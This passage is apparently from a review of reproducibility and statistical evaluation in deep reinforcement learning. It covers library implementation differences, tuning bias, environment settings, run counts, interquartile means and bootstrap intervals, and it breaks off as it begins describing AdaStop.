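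To test that assumption, Hundal and colleagues compared five implementations of PPO: the original, from OpenAI's Baselines, and those in RLlib, Stable Baselines3, Tianshou and CleanRL. They gave all five the same settings and trained each one five times on each of 56 Atari games, for a total of 1,400 runs. Half of the runs with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL were superhuman, meaning they scored above 1 on the human-normalised scale, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou.

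Part of this gap came from a misleading example in Tianshou's repository. Hundal and colleagues had followed each library's example code, and Tianshou's developers later confirmed that their example had caused the poor results. Tianshou's PPO may therefore work well when configured correctly, but a researcher who trusted the example would have got the same low scores and could have published them as the performance of PPO. RLlib's low scores remain unexplained.

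The three stronger versions were about equally good overall across the 56 games, but they differed significantly in nine individual games. The table gives mean scores for five of those nine.

| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with a 108,000-frame limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
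| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 |

The last column shows the effect of a single setting, the limit on episode length. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL ran the games through a package that stops every episode after 108,000 frames, about half an hour of play. Baselines used an older package with a higher limit. When Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the same limit, the significant differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis disappeared. Two other differences, in how the programs clip large gradients and average gradients across processes, did not matter. After Hundal and colleagues reported the differences in the remaining six games, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more inconsistencies, in how the programs handle time limits and clip value estimates, which may explain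 those differences.

The count of nine games is probably too high, because at the usual 5% threshold, 56 tests would flag about three games by chance even if the three programs were identical. Only Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull pass a threshold strict enough to allow for 56 tests, and only Chopper Command does once the episode limits match. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap in that game, where Baselines scores less than a fifth of what the other two programs score.

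A pilot study with five versions of DQN had already found differences of this kind. An agent that looks at the last four frames has fewer than four available when an episode begins. Stable Baselines3 fills the gap with copies of a frame, and Dopamine, a library from Google, fills it with zeros. Stable Baselines3 also starts reducing random actions immediately, whereas Dopamine waits until much later. Hundal and colleagues think this difference in exploration schedule matters more, since it directly changes what the agent does and so what data it learns from. They offer it as a possible explanation and did not test it separately. All five versions had nominally the same settings, so a list of those settings would not have revealed these differences.

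### A conclusion that changed with the code

Differences in score do not matter much if all implementations lead to the same conclusions. To find out whether they do, Hundal and colleagues repeated three experiments in which Islam and colleagues had looked for good DDPG settings on HalfCheetah. They chose that study partly because it described its settings and code in detail. They kept the settings but used the Stable Baselines3 implementation of DDPG, with five runs for each value.

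- Islam and colleagues had found that a network with layers of 400 and 300 units beat two smaller ones. In the repeat, it did no better than a network with two layers of 100.
- They had found that it was best to leave rewards unscaled. In the repeat, no scaling was better than any other.
- They had found that training on batches of 128 experiences beat batches of 64 or 32. The repeat agreed.

Two of the three conclusions therefore failed. In both cases, a clear win became a tie rather than a loss, so someone who followed the original advice with the newer library would have done no worse than with the alternative, but would not have gained the promised advantage.

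The experiment does not prove that the code was responsible. Hundal and colleagues compared new runs of the new program with the published results of the old one, so the seeds changed along with the code. Islam and colleagues had been unable to get stable results from DDPG, so rerunning the original program with new seeds might also have produced a tie.

### Where PPO's advantage came from

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, separated an algorithm from its code more cleanly. PPO had a reputation for outperforming TRPO, and researchers credited its new update rule, which clips each change to the policy. Engstrom and colleagues noticed that the standard PPO program also contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the program divides each reward by a running measure of how much returns vary,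 rescales observations, sets the starting weights in a particular way and gradually lowers the learning rate.

None of these additions is specific to PPO, so Engstrom and colleagues could add them to TRPO or remove them from PPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each combination on each of three MuJoCo tasks. The table gives mean returns.

| Update rule | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
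|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Hopper, the full PPO program beats plain TRPO by 470 points. Switching only TRPO's update rule to PPO's gains 99 points, while adding only PPO's code additions to TRPO gains 423. On Humanoid, TRPO with the code additions beats PPO. On Walker2d, PPO's update rule alone lowers plain TRPO's score by 56 points, but when both programs have the code additions, the rule adds 242 points, nearly half of PPO's total lead of 501 over plain TRPO. The effect of the update rule therefore depends on whether the code additions are present, so no single percentage describes how much those additions contribute.

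The search for good settings also favoured TRPO slightly. Engstrom and colleagues used PPO's additions unchanged from the standard program, but for TRPO they searched for the best combination and included one addition of their own. Some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid may come from that search.

A team that wrote PPO from the main idea of its paper would have built something like the version in the second row of the table and found little improvement over TRPO. This would have shown that the paper gave the wrong impression of what produced the published scores, not that the scores were wrong.

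### How tuning biases a comparison

Researchers running identical code still have to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the amount of random exploration. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, counted 16 in DQN and 25 in Rainbow, excluding those that describe the network. Most seem to matter. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, varied one setting at a time in 126 combinations of algorithm, task and hyperparameter. The worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only seven of these combinations.

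#### Testing on the tuning seeds

Researchers usually tune an agent by training it with many settings and keeping the one that scores best. Patterson and colleagues point out that the best of many noisy scores is a poor estimate of how good the best setting is. In supervised learning, the usual remedy is cross-validation, which relies on held-back data and has no obvious equivalent in reinforcement learning.

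Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, each with a true mean score of 500 and normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 100 between runs that differ only in seed. With one run per setting, the best score will average about 687. With three runs per setting, the best mean will still average about 608. In either case, the chosen setting will average 500 on new seeds. An equally good rival algorithm, run only once with its default settings, would on average seem about 187 points worse than the best of the 20 single runs.

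Eimer and colleagues measured this effect with PPO on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part arm. They used two automatic tuning methods, random search and DEHB. DEHB starts with short runs of many settings and gives longer runs to the promising ones. Lower scores are better.

| Seeds per setting in tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
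|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

DEHB found the settings that looked best during tuning but did worst on new seeds. It tries more settings for the same computing budget, which may make it more likely to pick one that scored well by chance. Some of the averages are imprecise (the 341 has a standard deviation of 183 between tuning attempts), but the 465 in the five-seed row has a standard deviation of only 25. Using more tuning seeds made random search more trustworthy, but not DEHB. A final test on new seeds shows how good the chosen setting is but does not improve it.

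The bias is worst when it benefits only one of the methods being compared. Eimer and colleagues warn against reporting results for a new method on its tuning seeds and for competing methods on new seeds. Readers often can't tell whether this has happened, because few papers list their tuning seeds.

#### Tuning one method harder than its rival

Repeating an experiment with new seeds does not correct for unequal tuning. If researchers spend weeks tuning their own method but run the competing method with default settings, theirs may perform better on any seed, but the advantage may come from the tuning. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recalls a prominent case. The developers of SimPLe, an algorithm that learns a model of the game, reported that it beat Rainbow at Atari after a short period of training. Another team then tuned Rainbow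 for short training, and it outperformed SimPLe by a wide margin.

Such mismatches arise easily. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) report in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* that researchers typically either inherit settings from earlier methods or tune them for the new one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tuning the competing method with at least as much care and computing power as the proposed method, and stating the budget.

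Counting tuning runs is only a rough way to equalise effort. The original hand-tuning of IDAAC, an algorithm for procedurally generated games, took 810 runs. On three of those games, Eimer and colleagues found that DEHB, an automated tuner, ranked slightly better on average with 64 runs. They therefore ask researchers to give every method the same budget and the same range of settings to search, and to test all of them on the same new seeds.

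*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) describes a protocol close to this. Every method gets 30 tuning trials, each with 20 seeds. The researchers then train the best setting with 100 new seeds on three of the tasks, and with 50 on the fourth because memory ran short. Tuning every method this fairly takes a lot of computation, up to 600 runs per method, although the tuner stops unpromising trials early.

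#### Scores that depend on tuning for each task

A comparison can be fair to both algorithms and still mislead a reader who has no time to tune. Adkins and colleagues define an algorithm's sensitivity as the difference between two averages over a set of tasks, with all scores on a common scale:

sensitivity = (average score with the best setting for each task) − (average score with the best single setting for all tasks)

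Suppose there are two tasks and three settings. One setting scores 1.0 on the first task and 0.2 on the second, another scores 0.3 and 0.9, and the third scores 0.7 on both. A paper that tuned for each task would report an average of 0.95, but someone who has to use one setting for both tasks can expect an average of no more than 0.7. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.25.

Adkins and colleagues measured the hyperparameter sensitivity of PPO and several variants in 4.3 million runs on five simulated bodies. The variants rescale some of the quantities that PPO learns from, and one argument for this was that it makes tuning easier. Three of them rescale PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than average. All three raised the tuned score but also raised sensitivity, in two cases by more than the score. No variant clearly improved both score and sensitivity. The study covered only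 four hyperparameters and five fairly similar tasks, and more varied tasks might well need settings that differ more.

### The settings of the environment

The game has settings too. Researchers define an algorithm for an abstract problem with states, actions, starting states, rewards, and rules for what follows each action. Castro argues that they should say exactly how a benchmark supplies each of these, and uses Atari to show that most papers describe this only loosely.

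| Part of the formal problem | Usual choice for Atari | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| State | Repeat each action for 4 frames and show the last 4 processed images | The agent reacts less often but can see movement |
| Actions | Offer only the joystick positions that make a difference in that game | Phoenix has 8 actions instead of 18 |
| Starting state | Do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30 | Episodes begin differently |
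| Reward | Cut every reward to between −1 and 1 | Gaining 1 point and gaining 1,000 look the same |
| Rules | End the episode when a life is lost, or only when the game is over | Libraries disagree |

Castro trained DQN with different choices for the number of repeated frames, the number of images, the set of actions and the treatment of lost lives. All four could change its scores considerably.

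Whether losing a life ends the episode is a small setting, but it changes what the agent learns. When an episode ends, the target DQN learns from is only the reward just received, with no value added for the next action. Suppose an agent loses one of its three lives and could expect a discounted 10 points from the other two. If the episode continues, the target for the fatal move is about 10, and the agent learns that dying does little harm. If the episode ends, the target is 0, and the agent learns to avoid dying. By default, losing a life does not end the episode in Dopamine or in Gymnasium, a widely used package of environments, but it does in CleanRL and Stable Baselines3.

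Papers also need to state how much weight the agent gives future rewards and how long it trains. Most agents train on discounted rewards, but researchers report undiscounted scores, so they evaluate the agent on a different quantity from the one it optimised. Training on Atari ranges from 400,000 to 200 million frames, and Castro cites Obando-Ceron and colleagues as evidence that the ranking of algorithms can depend on how long the agents train.

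Castro does not claim that any of these choices is correct, but argues that a company that wants to use DQN for something other than Atari needs to know how much of DQN's success came from the algorithm and how much from preparing the game. However, researchers can only list the settings they know about. Nobody seems to have chosen the different episode limits that doubled the Atlantis score in Baselines. They were defaults in a package that the library relied on, and were found only by comparing programs. Stored data can also lose such details. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) notes that a standard tool for recovering the environment behind a dataset sometimes leaves out steps such as resizing or stacking the images.

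### Checklists, shared code and logged runs

In 2019, the NeurIPS conference required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist and asked them to share their code voluntarily. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the results, which cover machine learning as a whole. About 40% of submissions came with code, and 74.4% of accepted papers had it by the final version, up from less than half the year before.

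The checklist itself had less obvious effects. Only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful for judging a paper. Error bars were marked as not applicable for 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. Reviewers reported 5,298 times that code was available, but looked at it in only 2,255 cases. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved papers, and did not know how accurate the checklist answers were. Even accurate answers do not guarantee a fair comparison, because authors can truthfully list every algorithm's final settings after tuning only their own algorithm.

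Papers also seem to omit much that their authors know. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors with solid results may have been more willing to help, so the difference may overstate how much their help mattered.

Shared code solves many of these problems at first, but the packages it depends on change, and old programs stop working or behave differently. Huang and colleagues therefore store complete training records in Open RL Benchmark, which held nearly 25,000 runs in 2024, representing more than eight years of computing time. Each record contains all the settings, the exact versions of the supporting packages, and the command that started the run, including its seed. For runs made with CleanRL, a tool prints the commands needed to rebuild the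 software and repeat the run.

These records let researchers change one thing at a time. In one demonstration, Huang and colleagues retrieved the code and commands behind existing PPO runs, replaced only the method for calculating the value network's targets, and trained again. The replacement did worse on Atari and about equally well on the other tasks. The researchers did not have to guess how someone else had configured PPO, and they could compare their results with the stored runs.

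Logging preserves whatever a program did, including its peculiarities, so a log from before the episode limit was fixed would reproduce the inflated Atlantis scores. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the libraries in their collection evaluate agents differently and use different names for the same measurements, and that the collection lacks proper version tracking for its runs. Hundal and colleagues recommend that developers routinely test their implementations against those in other libraries to catch errors in the programs themselves, though this would miss any error that all the libraries share.

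Hardware can also affect results. Huang and colleagues describe a comparison in which one program for training on many processors at once learned noticeably differently on different machines, even with identical hyperparameters. A second program, designed to avoid this, learned consistently. A full record must therefore include the machine, at least when processor speed affects the order of training.

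### An exact repeat of a lucky run

A team can meet all these standards, and even remove every source of randomness as Nagarajan and colleagues did, and still draw a conclusion that does not hold for another random seed.

The one-seed DEHB result could be such a case. If Eimer and colleagues had published only the tuned score of 71, with everything needed to repeat it, every laboratory that ran the program would have confirmed that it scores 71 with that seed. The methods would have been fully reproducible. But the conclusion that these settings work well for PPO on Acrobot is false and would not have been reproducible on new seeds, where the average score was 341.

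Exact repetition is still useful because it makes the false claim easy to expose. A sceptic can change the seed and run the program again, without writing a new version and arguing about whether it is faithful. Exact repetition also helps developers find faults. If training collapses after three million steps, they can replay the same run and watch what happens just before the collapse, whereas a run with new random numbers might not collapse.

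It could also settle the question that the DDPG study left open. A team could reproduce one of the published runs with the original program, to check that nothing else had changed, and then train with new seeds. If the larger network lost its advantage, the original result was probably luck. If it kept its advantage in the old program but not in the new one, the difference would come from the code, and the advice would hold only for people who use that program.

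## How many runs a comparison between algorithms needs

Suppose a paper reports that algorithm A outscores algorithm B, and another team retrains both with new seeds. Whether A scores higher again depends partly on chance. The team can estimate the probability that it will from the true difference between the algorithms, the variation between runs and the number of runs. Researchers have little control over the first two, but they choose the number of runs.

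### False alarms and missed differences

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five runs of the same DDPG program on HalfCheetah, labelling the sets Algo1 and Algo2 as if they were different algorithms. Algo1 scored higher. A t-test gave p = 0.031, and a 95% bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points, so Algo1 would have counted as the better algorithm by the usual standards.

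A false positive is a difference found where none exists. A test at the 5% level should produce a false positive in about one of every 20 comparisons between equally good algorithms. Henderson and colleagues had reported one case in which two groups of identical runs looked like different algorithms, and Colas and colleagues measured how often this happens. They repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of one version of DDPG and tested for a difference. With fewer than ten runs per group, the bootstrap test gave a false positive about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which allows the two algorithms to have different spreads, did so slightly more than 5% of the time. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs, although their results come from a single algorithm on a single task.

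A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. Colas and colleagues also compared two versions of DDPG, one with random noise added to its actions and the other with random noise added to its network weights. Five runs of each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905, and the t-test found no significant difference (p = 0.1). They calculated that the test had only a 49% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, and that ten runs of each would raise the chance to 81%. With ten runs of each, the means were 3,690 and 5,323, and p fell to 0.0037.

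Low power also makes positive findings less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 200 new algorithms, of which 20 beat the old one by one standard deviation and 180 are exactly as good as it. With five runs each, a t-test at the 5% level detects about 6 of the 20. By chance, 4 or 5 of the other 180 also appear significantly better, so more than four in ten of the significant improvements are false. With 16 runs each, the test detects about 16 of the 20, and the share that are false falls to about a fifth.

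The real improvements among those findings also tend to look larger than they are. With five runs each, a difference has to exceed about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant, so a true difference of one standard deviation usually reaches significance only when chance has exaggerated it.

### The sample-size formula

For two algorithms with bell-shaped scores and the same standard deviation σ, each algorithm needs approximately

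n ≈ 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ²

runs, where δ is the smallest true difference that the researcher wants to detect. The number z₁ sets the rate of false positives and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number z₂ sets the power and is 0.84 for 80%.

The formula follows from the standard error of the difference between the two means, which is σ√(2/n). An observed difference is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of this, the true difference must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So δ must equal 2.80 × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula.

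When δ equals σ, each algorithm needs 2 × 2.80², or about 16 runs. Detecting half that difference takes about 63 runs per algorithm, because halving δ quadruples n. The last column below gives the chance, for each difference, that a random run of the better algorithm beats a random run of the other.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Runs per algorithm | Chance that the better algorithm wins a single pairing |
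|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 92% |
| 1 | 16 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 252 | 57% |

A t-test needs one or two more runs than the formula gives, because it estimates σ from the same data. Colas and colleagues arrived at ten runs in their example, where the formula gives 12, because they used a one-sided test, which tests only whether one particular algorithm is better.

#### When the spread is unknown

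Researchers rarely know σ in advance, and an estimate from a small pilot study can be far off. Colas and colleagues describe a case that requires 17 runs per algorithm. A pilot of five runs could easily underestimate σ by 40%, and the calculation would then give seven runs, which have only about a one in two chance of detecting the difference. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, followed by more runs than the calculation prescribes.

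Rare failures make small pilots less reliable. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, and about 5% of the runs ended very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), in which case the estimated mean is too high and the estimated spread too small. About 20 runs were enough to show the spread, and 30 to estimate the mean. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs almost never support a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few if the distribution is very skewed.

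#### Pairing the runs

They also recommend pairing runs, so that both algorithms face the same starting positions and other chance events, and analysing the difference within each pair. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. This works only if the environment has its own random number generator. If the agent and environment share one, a larger network draws more random numbers for its starting weights, so the two agents start in different places.

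It is uncertain how much pairing reduces the number of runs needed in deep reinforcement learning. When Bjorck and colleagues gave pairs of DrQ-v2 runs the same starting weights and first experiences, the final scores of the two runs in a pair were almost uncorrelated. Pairing probably helps more when the environment itself makes some runs much harder than others.

### How many runs researchers report

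*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) counted the runs in the deep reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 18 papers with MuJoCo tasks, 11 used three to five runs and only three used more than ten.

Studies with only a few runs are still easy to find in 2026. *GzDRL* used five runs per condition in its reproducibility test and plotted a band of one standard deviation around the mean. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains language-model agents to do machine learning work, reports three seeds per method. There are exceptions, such as Tanaka and Mahmood, who trained 100 runs per task to measure variation.

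Three runs can be enough when the difference between algorithms is large compared with the spread between runs. In *MLToolBench*, the new method succeeded 48.0% of the time on tasks unlike those in training and the older one 43.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points for each. A gap of five standard deviations is hard to attribute to luck. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and a measured value of 1.0 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3. But all four groups of runs in the study had standard deviations of about 1 point or less, which makes the upper end of that range unlikely.

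*What Broke & Why* (2026), also on reinforcement learning for language models, found a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With that much variation, establishing a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99. Many published gains are about 2 points, but "almost nobody runs a hundred seeds". Three runs may therefore be enough to establish a 5-point gain in one project but provide almost no evidence for the same gain in another where results vary more between seeds.

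### Making a few runs go further

Most teams can manage only three to ten runs per game, so Agarwal and colleagues developed a five-step procedure to analyse them better. Ten runs give little information about an algorithm's performance on one game, but ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores.

1. Put all scores on a common scale, such as the human-normalised one for Atari. The choice of scale can distort the result. On Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games, papers often divided each score by PPO's, and a few games then dominated the average. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead.

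2. Calculate the interquartile mean (IQM). Pool the scores from all runs and games, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. With 260 scores, this leaves 130.

3. Estimate the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. For each game separately, draw ten scores at random from its ten runs, allowing repeats. Calculate the IQM of the 260 drawn scores, and repeat the whole procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting IQMs form the interval. Drawing separately for each game keeps every game's weight the same.

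4. Plot a performance profile. For every possible score τ, the curve shows the fraction of runs that scored above τ. If one algorithm's curve lies above the other's everywhere, it is better at every level. Often the curves cross. On Atari, for example, IQN seems better than Rainbow at reaching scores above 2, twice the human level, but worse at reaching lower ones.

5. Calculate the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen game. If X scores 3, 5 and 7 on a game and Y scores 4, 4 and 6, X wins five of the nine possible pairings, or 56%. The average over all games is the probability of improvement. It ignores the size of each win, so an algorithm that is 1% better everywhere can look the same as one that is 100% better.

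The bootstrap resamples only the runs that the team has carried out, so it cannot reveal a kind of failure that never occurred in them. With three runs per game, the resampled scores have on average only two-thirds of the true variance, so an interval for the mean is about 18% too narrow. With ten runs, it is about 5% too narrow.

#### Judging a difference between two algorithms

Agarwal and colleagues oppose tests that divide results into significant and not significant. A non-significant result does not show that two algorithms perform equally well, and with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. A confidence interval for the difference shows how large it is and how uncertain the estimate is.

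Comparing two separate intervals by eye is less reliable than computing an interval for the difference. For example, if two algorithms have means of 0.60 and 0.75, each with a standard error of 0.05, their 95% intervals run from 0.50 to 0.70 and from 0.65 to 0.85, so they overlap. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.29, which excludes zero.

#### What happens to the worst runs

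Suppose eight runs have normalised scores of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 3.0. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the other four, which gives 0.6. The ordinary mean is 0.8, mainly because of the score of 3.0. If that run had scored 30, the mean would be about 4.2 and the IQM would still be 0.6. This is why Agarwal and colleagues prefer the IQM to the mean. They prefer it to the median because it uses half of the scores rather than only the middle one or two, and so gives narrower intervals.

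Now let the two worst runs fall to −1, far below a random player.

| Measure | Original scores | Two worst scores lowered to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Share of runs above 0 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Optimality gap | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 0.05 | −1.00 |

The IQM stays the same, and would even if the two runs fell to −1,000, so it doesn't show a reader concerned about failures how bad the worst quarter is. The performance profile does show the change, as does the optimality gap, another measure that Agarwal and colleagues recommend. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target, here 1.0. Scores above the target count as a shortfall of zero, so an excellent run cannot make up for a terrible one.

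Patterson and colleagues found rare but catastrophic DQN failures in nearly every simple environment they tested. Some agents in a lunar landing game flew off into space, and a few in a cliff-walking task learned to jump off immediately every time. The IQM would drop these agents as outliers. Patterson and colleagues consider the IQM more useful across a collection of games, where some are trivial and others nearly impossible. Even there, the lowest quarter, which the IQM discards, can contain failed runs on ordinary games as well as runs on impossible ones. Tanaka and Mahmood's IPR-90 keeps more of the range but still leaves out the worst 5%.

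For claims about individual agents, Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, a range that contains a stated share of future runs with a stated confidence. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, it takes 46 runs for the range from worst to best to cover 90% of future runs with 95% confidence.

#### The Atari 100k case study

Agarwal and colleagues tested these ideas on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent only 100,000 steps, two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Most earlier results came from three or five runs and used the median game score. The team trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew smaller sets of runs at random to see what a typical study might have found.

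- The published medians were often far too high or too low. An algorithm called DER may be better than another called OTR, although the published figures put them the other way round.
- With few runs, the median was also biased. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the one with 100. That is more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over its rival DrQ.
- When the researchers artificially raised one set of SPR scores by 25%, they needed 25 runs to detect the improvement from medians. For a 10% rise they needed 100. The IQM required fewer.
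- Two experiments with the same algorithm could still give medians 20% apart, even with 100 runs each.

They concluded that estimating medians on this benchmark takes 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers considered enough. To check the bootstrap intervals, they treated the score from 200 runs of DER as the true value and counted how often intervals from smaller samples contained it. With three runs the intervals were too narrow, but with ten the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

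The same methods weakened many published claims on other benchmarks. On the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly improved on. On Procgen, several algorithms had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the ones they were said to surpass, and one had a 40% to 50% chance. If scores were normally distributed, a 70% chance would correspond to a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, which takes 29 runs per algorithm to detect on a single game. The Procgen comparison used ten, although pooling 16 games partly makes up for the smaller number.

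### When the intervals themselves are wrong

Jordan and colleagues doubt that better statistics can make benchmarks with few runs reliable. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments, such as gridworlds and a cart balancing a pole. These roughly 37 million runs were enough to treat the results as the true distributions. By sampling from them, they simulated 1,000 studies at each of six sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and environment. They checked whether the 95% bootstrap intervals for all eight algorithms contained the true values.

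The number of runs Jordan and colleagues needed for valid confidence intervals depended on how they weighted the environments. They either weighted every environment equally or chose the weights through a mathematical game, so that no algorithm could rank first merely because of the choice of weights. With game-based weights for both the environments and the reference algorithms, the intervals were valid from about ten runs, but only because they were too wide to separate the algorithms. With equal weights, the intervals failed too often in small samples. Jordan and colleagues plot the failure rates without listing them, and they give two different thresholds for equal weights, 50 runs in one place and more than 100 in another. Overall, they advise against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 runs per pair of algorithm and environment.

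*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), also with Jordan as first author, reports exact failure rates from a separate, earlier experiment. It covered four algorithms on nine simple environments, with 1,000 simulated studies at each sample size.

| Runs per algorithm and environment | Failure rate of bootstrap intervals (target: at most 5%) | Pairs of algorithms that the intervals separated |
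|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.2% | 11% |
| 30 | 9.2% | 37% |
| 100 | 8.4% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 6.9% | 83% |

The rise from 5.7% to 6.9% in the last two rows could easily be chance. With ten runs, the intervals failed about twice as often as they should and still separated only 11% of the pairs. The highest share, 83%, is five of the six pairs, and the two algorithms in the sixth were nearly equal. A more conservative type of interval almost never failed with 1,000 runs, but it separated only 34% of the pairs.

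These results seem to contradict the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that ten runs are enough for a valid interval, but the two groups set different tests. Agarwal and colleagues checked the interval for one algorithm at a time, on 26 games, using the median and the IQM. Jordan and colleagues required all eight intervals to be correct at once, and they used the mean because they wanted the worst runs to count. Some of their algorithms also drew settings such as the learning rate at random for each run, which adds variation that runs with fixed settings do not have. A team comparing two algorithms with fixed settings may therefore need fewer than 100 runs. An interval can also be valid but too wide to be useful, so ten runs may be enough to report uncertainty honestly but not to rank the algorithms.

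#### The cost of a reliable ranking

Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computing as widely cited studies that used one, three or five runs. Five runs on the full set of Atari games take 1,000 days on one graphics processor, so a twentyfold increase would take 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

Even 100 runs may not be enough to tell which algorithm is best. When the leading algorithms were close, it could take hundreds or thousands of runs per pair, in line with the sample-size formula. Adding environments reduced the uncertainty, and so did comparing fewer algorithms, unless the remaining ones were nearly equal. These problems were small, so the prospects for reliable comparisons on larger ones are poor, although nobody has measured whether the same numbers apply to Atari.

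### Testing why a method works

Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating benchmarks as the main evidence for a new idea. They argue that a reliable ranking often takes too much computation, and that it shows which algorithm did better but not why. They want researchers to add controlled experiments that test an explanation, which they call scientific testing. Nearly all of the 144 empirical papers in their survey of NeurIPS 2022 compared performance, but only 51 included such an experiment. Castro also calls for valuing understanding over scores.

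Jordan and colleagues illustrate the idea with two exploration methods. One gives the agent a bonus for trying actions it has rarely taken, and the other starts some episodes in places the agent has rarely visited. They ask whether each method improves the agent's choices everywhere or only along its usual route, whereas a benchmark would compare the methods' scores.

One experiment used a small maze of four rooms with two goals, one worth 5 points and 10 steps away, the other worth 10 points and 17 steps away. It trained each agent 100 times and compared the value of each resulting policy from every position with the best achievable value. Changing the starting positions improved the policy over a larger part of the maze than the bonus did. Surprisingly, no method came close to the best values everywhere, which raised the question of whether the agents' fixed learning rate was to blame.

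Another experiment varied the size of the bonus. When it was too small, the agent settled for the nearby goal. When it was very large, the agent practically ignored the real rewards until the bonus had worn off. A benchmark with a single bonus size would have shown only whether that size worked.

Controlled tests still need enough runs when the outcome varies by chance, and a result from a small maze may not carry over to a large neural network. But they can require much less computation, because the researcher can choose a question that fits the computation available. If a team has only enough for one long run, Jordan and colleagues suggest saving the agent midway, switching its exploration method for a short time, measuring the effect, and then restoring the saved agent to try another method. This can show what the change does to that agent, but not how other runs would have turned out.

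Engstrom and colleagues' work on PPO combines the two approaches. They measured performance on ordinary benchmark tasks, and they learned where PPO's advantage over TRPO came from by moving code additions from one algorithm to the other. Someone choosing between two finished products still needs a direct comparison, whatever explains the difference.

### Spending fewer runs, or cheaper ones

#### Stopping early

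Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes compute if the difference is obvious after the first few. But testing after every batch and stopping at the first significant result produces more false positives, because each test is another chance for one. If scores are normally distributed, testing the accumulated runs five times at the 5% level raises the overall false-positive rate to about 14%.

Mathieu and colleagues designed AdaStop to allow repeated looks without this inflation. It works as follows for two algorithms.

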